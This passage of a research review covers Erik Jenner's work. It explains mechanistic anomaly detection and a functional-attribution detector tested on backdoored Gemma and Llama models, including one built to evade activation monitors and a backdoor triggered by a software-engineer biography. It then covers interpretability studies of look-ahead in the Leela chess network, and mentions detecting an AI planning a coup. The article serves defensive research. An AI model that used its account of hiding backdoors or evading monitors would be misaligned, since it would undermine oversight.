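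A reader of Jenner's introduction raised the other objection. The vault example assumes that the network predicts a diamond because it has inferred that the diamond is there, but it might instead have learned to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both kinds of prediction match on all the trusted data, so the explanation researchers find from that data could be the wrong one. If a robber fooled the cameras, the person would still believe the diamond was safe, the explanation would still apply, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

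Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that he had glossed over it. He distinguished two situations. In the first, people can check an answer with enough effort, so they could build a trusted dataset broad enough to let them treat everything outside it as suspicious. The detector would then mainly catch rare but disastrous failures, which Jenner still thought worthwhile. In the second, nobody can check the answer, and the detector has to generalize correctly from easy cases to hard ones. Jenner accepted that this requires something more, which could be interpretability or a training method that makes a network more likely to learn to report the facts than people's beliefs about them. He was "far from confident" that such training methods would work, but he thought that using interpretability to solve the problem was speculative too.

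The reply narrows the claim considerably. It is a good reason to work on MAD for cases that people can check with effort, but for the hardest cases it mostly shows what is missing. EleutherAI tested part of this problem by moving from easy questions to hard ones, and the detectors were unreliable.

### Functional attribution

Later work that Jenner co-authored found that activation monitors are vulnerable to deliberate evasion. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites this as a reason to look for a detector that doesn't examine activations. The paper was presented at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

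The method makes many small random changes to a network's parameters, or numerical settings, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures how well the network still supports its original answer on the new input and how well it does on each trusted input. If the same internal mechanism handles two inputs, a change that damages one answer should tend to damage the other. The score is the correlation between the new input's results and those of the trusted inputs. A low correlation means that nothing in the trusted data explains the new answer, so the method flags it.

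Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why a hidden mechanism should show up this way. If a backdoor depended on the same parameters as normal behaviour, installing it would noticeably damage normal performance. A well-hidden backdoor therefore has to rely mostly on parameters that barely affect normal behaviour. They found this pattern in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, but note that larger models may differ.

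On language models with backdoors, the new method did much better than earlier detectors. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 2B gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.982. The best of the four activation-based detectors reached 0.761, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.554, barely better than guessing. The new method also scored 1.000 on a model designed to evade activation-based detection.

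Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers on how well they stopped attacks and preserved accuracy on normal images. A defence with no effect scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training data, the best online version of the method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% tampered, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so the method offered little protection against the rarest backdoors. Keenan and colleagues also picked the alarm threshold that gave the best result for each detector, whereas someone using the method in practice would have to choose one without knowing which inputs were anomalous.

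Speed is another limit. The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Using fewer random changes would make it faster, and Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only to check the suspicious cases. The method also needs trusted data in which both the answers and the reasons for them are normal. In one image test, contaminating 5% of the trusted data with the backdoor's trigger reduced the AUROC of one version from 0.997 to 0.878.

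Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on a quirky model that does addition, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used an offline version, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Addition had also been among the easiest tasks for EleutherAI's detectors, and several had already scored 1.000 on it. The paper reports no results for the tasks where those detectors failed, such as Llama's answers about city populations.

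## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing network

Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its neural network looks ahead to future moves when choosing its next one. Jenner had been trying to work out in theory what makes a good high-level explanation of a network, and he wanted to see what obstacles came up when explaining a real network.

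Good human players and conventional chess programs work out what could happen several moves ahead. A neural network might do something similar, or it might rely on rules of thumb about the current position. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to recognise that pattern without considering later moves.

Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program, which explores many possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues left out the search program and had the network choose each move in a single pass, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network still plays very well without search. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

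### The network and the puzzles

The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares on the board, as a language model does for each word or word fragment in a text. Researchers can therefore examine or change what the network has computed for a particular square.

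Leela's final score for a move depends only on the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

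Jenner and his coauthors started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning first move. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than a 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find. From the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's first reply was fairly predictable. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

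In a blog post also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner wrote that the results were noisy and often small until the team used the weaker network to filter the puzzles. Many of the original puzzles were probably easy to solve by pattern matching. Filtering made the results much clearer, but they apply only to unusually tactical positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the others.

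### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on a particular set of activations. Like causal scrubbing, it replaces those activations with ones from a different input, but it doesn't require a proposed explanation to test. If the output changes a lot, the original activations contained information the output depended on.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that made Leela reject the original move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

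They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the right move. Replacing the activations for the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a reduction of that size gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13.

In other words, the probability of the right move falls from 50% to about 13%.

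Two other squares were bound to matter: the one that differed between the two positions, and the target square of the first move, which directly affects the final score. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because the strongest of the 61 squares could differ from puzzle to puzzle.

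The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target mattered most in the late ones. We would expect this pattern if the network computes something about the rook on h4 and then uses it to score the knight move to g6. The target of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious.

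### Ablation

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Jenner and colleagues used it on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in its input. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes a table of 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Each weight determines how much information one square receives from the other.

Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other head. It often moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which the paper describes as moving it "backward in time". Setting the single attention weight responsible for this transfer to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much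 smaller effect. But those weights mattered more in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares, so L12H12 may do something else in those puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suspected Leela uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took puzzles with solutions longer than three moves and blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking information in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

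### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to find the target square of the third move, given the target of the first. It gives each square y the score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y and h_t are the activations for y and for the first move's target. U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and they reduce each set of 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. Its form copies the way an attention head such as L12H12 calculates its weights.

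The probe found the right square after layer 12 on 92% of puzzles it hadn't seen in training. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so most of the probe's accuracy depended on what Leela had learned.

In a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the probe result alone would have been hard to interpret, because a network can contain information without using it. The patching and ablation results show that Leela does use information on these squares, but connecting those results to future moves takes some interpretation. The methods therefore support each other. The effects were also uneven, with practically none in some puzzles.

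### Look-ahead and search

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela uses look-ahead, meaning that it represents specific future moves and uses them to choose its current move. They do not claim that it searches, which would require comparing several possible lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching by examining one promising line and, if that line fails, choosing a safe alternative without comparing that alternative's consequences.

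Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines. He told AXRP about an unpublished test on a few positions with two different ways to start a checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the team interfered with one of them, but not when they interfered with both. They never found a good way to repeat this across many puzzles.

The paper also doesn't explain exactly how the look-ahead works, or how Leela combines it with rules of thumb. Look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess, so the result is weak evidence about whether language models do anything similar.

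### The objection from pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the network might have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can block the check on h6. The network would still need information about h4 to recognise the pattern, so patching that square would damage its performance in the same way. The commenter argued that real look-ahead would also work on combinations unlike anything in the training data.

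Jenner saw these as points on a spectrum. A network could memorise the pattern for those exact squares, recognise its mirror image too, or learn more general facts about pieces that can't safely capture. He guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle. The attention heads were his main reason for thinking that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms in many positions.

The commenter then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are unlike most positions in real games, and published the results as *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network also estimates its chance of winning, and that estimate should be close to 100% if it has found a forced checkmate. But in the checkmate problems where it chose the right first move, the estimate was only about 40%, against about 30% where it chose wrongly. Jenner replied that the problems were probably so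 hard that Leela often chose the right move because it looked natural, without computing why it worked. He had filtered such cases out of his own puzzles. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

The test is good evidence that Leela doesn't usually calculate difficult problems to the end, but it is weaker evidence against the paper, which makes a narrower claim about easier positions.

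Work on another chess transformer suggests that such networks can generalise somewhat beyond the patterns in their training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed from the training data any position that can only arise after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, close to its 58.8% on ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time, but only 14% of its moves were among the ten best according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the network looked ahead.

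### Further ahead, and along more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied Jenner's methods to the same network on longer puzzles. A probe found some information about the seventh move (the player's fourth), with accuracy that was low but higher than on an untrained network. Patching also showed that the fifth move's target square mattered in most types of puzzle.

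Attention head L12H12 moved information from the target square of the fifth move as well as the third. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths, which supports Jenner's view that it does more than store separate patterns. But the head mattered most when the opponent captured a piece that had just moved and when the line ended in checkmate, while other heads mattered more in other types of position. A fully general algorithm shouldn't need so many special cases, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

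Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is closer to evidence of search than anything in the original paper, although it covers only short lines in positions where two first moves were about equally likely.

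In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a newer Leela network down into separate features and traced how these affected each other. In a position where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4, features for a rook attack were active on h4 and influenced the score of the knight move. Jenner's main example uses the same tactic, so this result supports his finding with a different method and network.

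On average, the network's two preferred moves shared only about 7% of their most influential features. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. That alone isn't search, since a network could score two moves separately without computing what happens after either.

### When other preferences override look-ahead

Even if a network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers changed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

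They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The third move's target was again unusually important. Setting the same weight in L12H12 to zero again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move's target up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

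Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the late layers favor safe moves. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, but in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. To test their explanation, they changed the activations in layer 13 to reduce the network's emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is strong evidence that a preference for safety affects the outcome, but that preference may not be the whole explanation. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles often reward aggressive play, so some of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive in general, not from restoring a move it had already found.

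The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of an external search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average.

Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network, which gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%. Disabling a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns near the king raised this to 90.6%. They attributed the low probability to too much weight on defence. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) draws on interpretability results from the smaller network to try to train the newer one to play better without search.

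The forgotten puzzles matter for AI safety because they show that finding an algorithm inside a network does not guarantee that the network's output will follow it. This limits what interpretability can predict, and FLI currently requires interpretability research to help analyse a system's future behaviour.

### Jenner's assessment

In his post, Jenner gave rough percentages for his original motives. About 35% was to get practical experience explaining complex algorithms at a high level and to identify the main obstacles. About 10% was to give researchers a simple but real example of learned search to study, and another 10% was to find out whether such search arises naturally. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun, interesting and a good way to build skills.

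Jenner thought the project had gone well as science, but that it "doesn't look great in terms of AI safety impact". The team had found evidence of look-ahead surprisingly easily without learning much about how Leela works, though he had assumed the two would go together. He also didn't feel he had learned much about how to define a good high-level explanation. He had no previous experience of interpretability research and spent about three to four months of full-time work on the project.

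Jenner also had doubts about the original case for the work. A vague overview of a network might not be useful for safety, and probes may be an easier way to find a particular dangerous mechanism. The usual worry about learned search concerns a general-purpose search process with an explicit goal, which could pursue a harmful goal as effectively as a good one. He thought it very unlikely that Leela contains anything like that. He admitted that he hadn't thought in much detail at the start about how the project would improve safety, and that he hadn't chosen it purely for its safety impact.

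One reader was more optimistic and suggested that similar methods might reveal whether a future AI was planning a coup. Jenner agreed that an explicit goal might matter less for this than he had implied, but he thought such a use was still far away. In chess, researchers know the rules and can use stronger engines to check why a move is good, but they have no such reference for an AI system acting in the real world. Even for Leela, he said, the results couldn't show whether the network was really trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually leads to winning.

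He did expect the technique of filtering with a weaker model to be useful beyond chess, because it directs attention to what only the stronger model can do. He had no concrete plans to continue the work himself, but told AXRP that he would like to see something similar for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such result, from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The model represented a goal in advance and used it to shape the text leading up to that goal, though only within a single line.

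### Contributions and funding

Jenner led the chess project, ran experiments and wrote the paper. Shreyas Kapur built much of the software, Vasil Georgiev first noticed L12H12, and Stuart Russell advised the team. All the experiments together needed about a day on a fast graphics processor.

In their acknowledgments, Jenner and colleagues credit "funding from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and the AI2050 program", which belongs to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. They give a grant number only for the Schmidt Futures money, and they don't say which people or costs each funder paid for.
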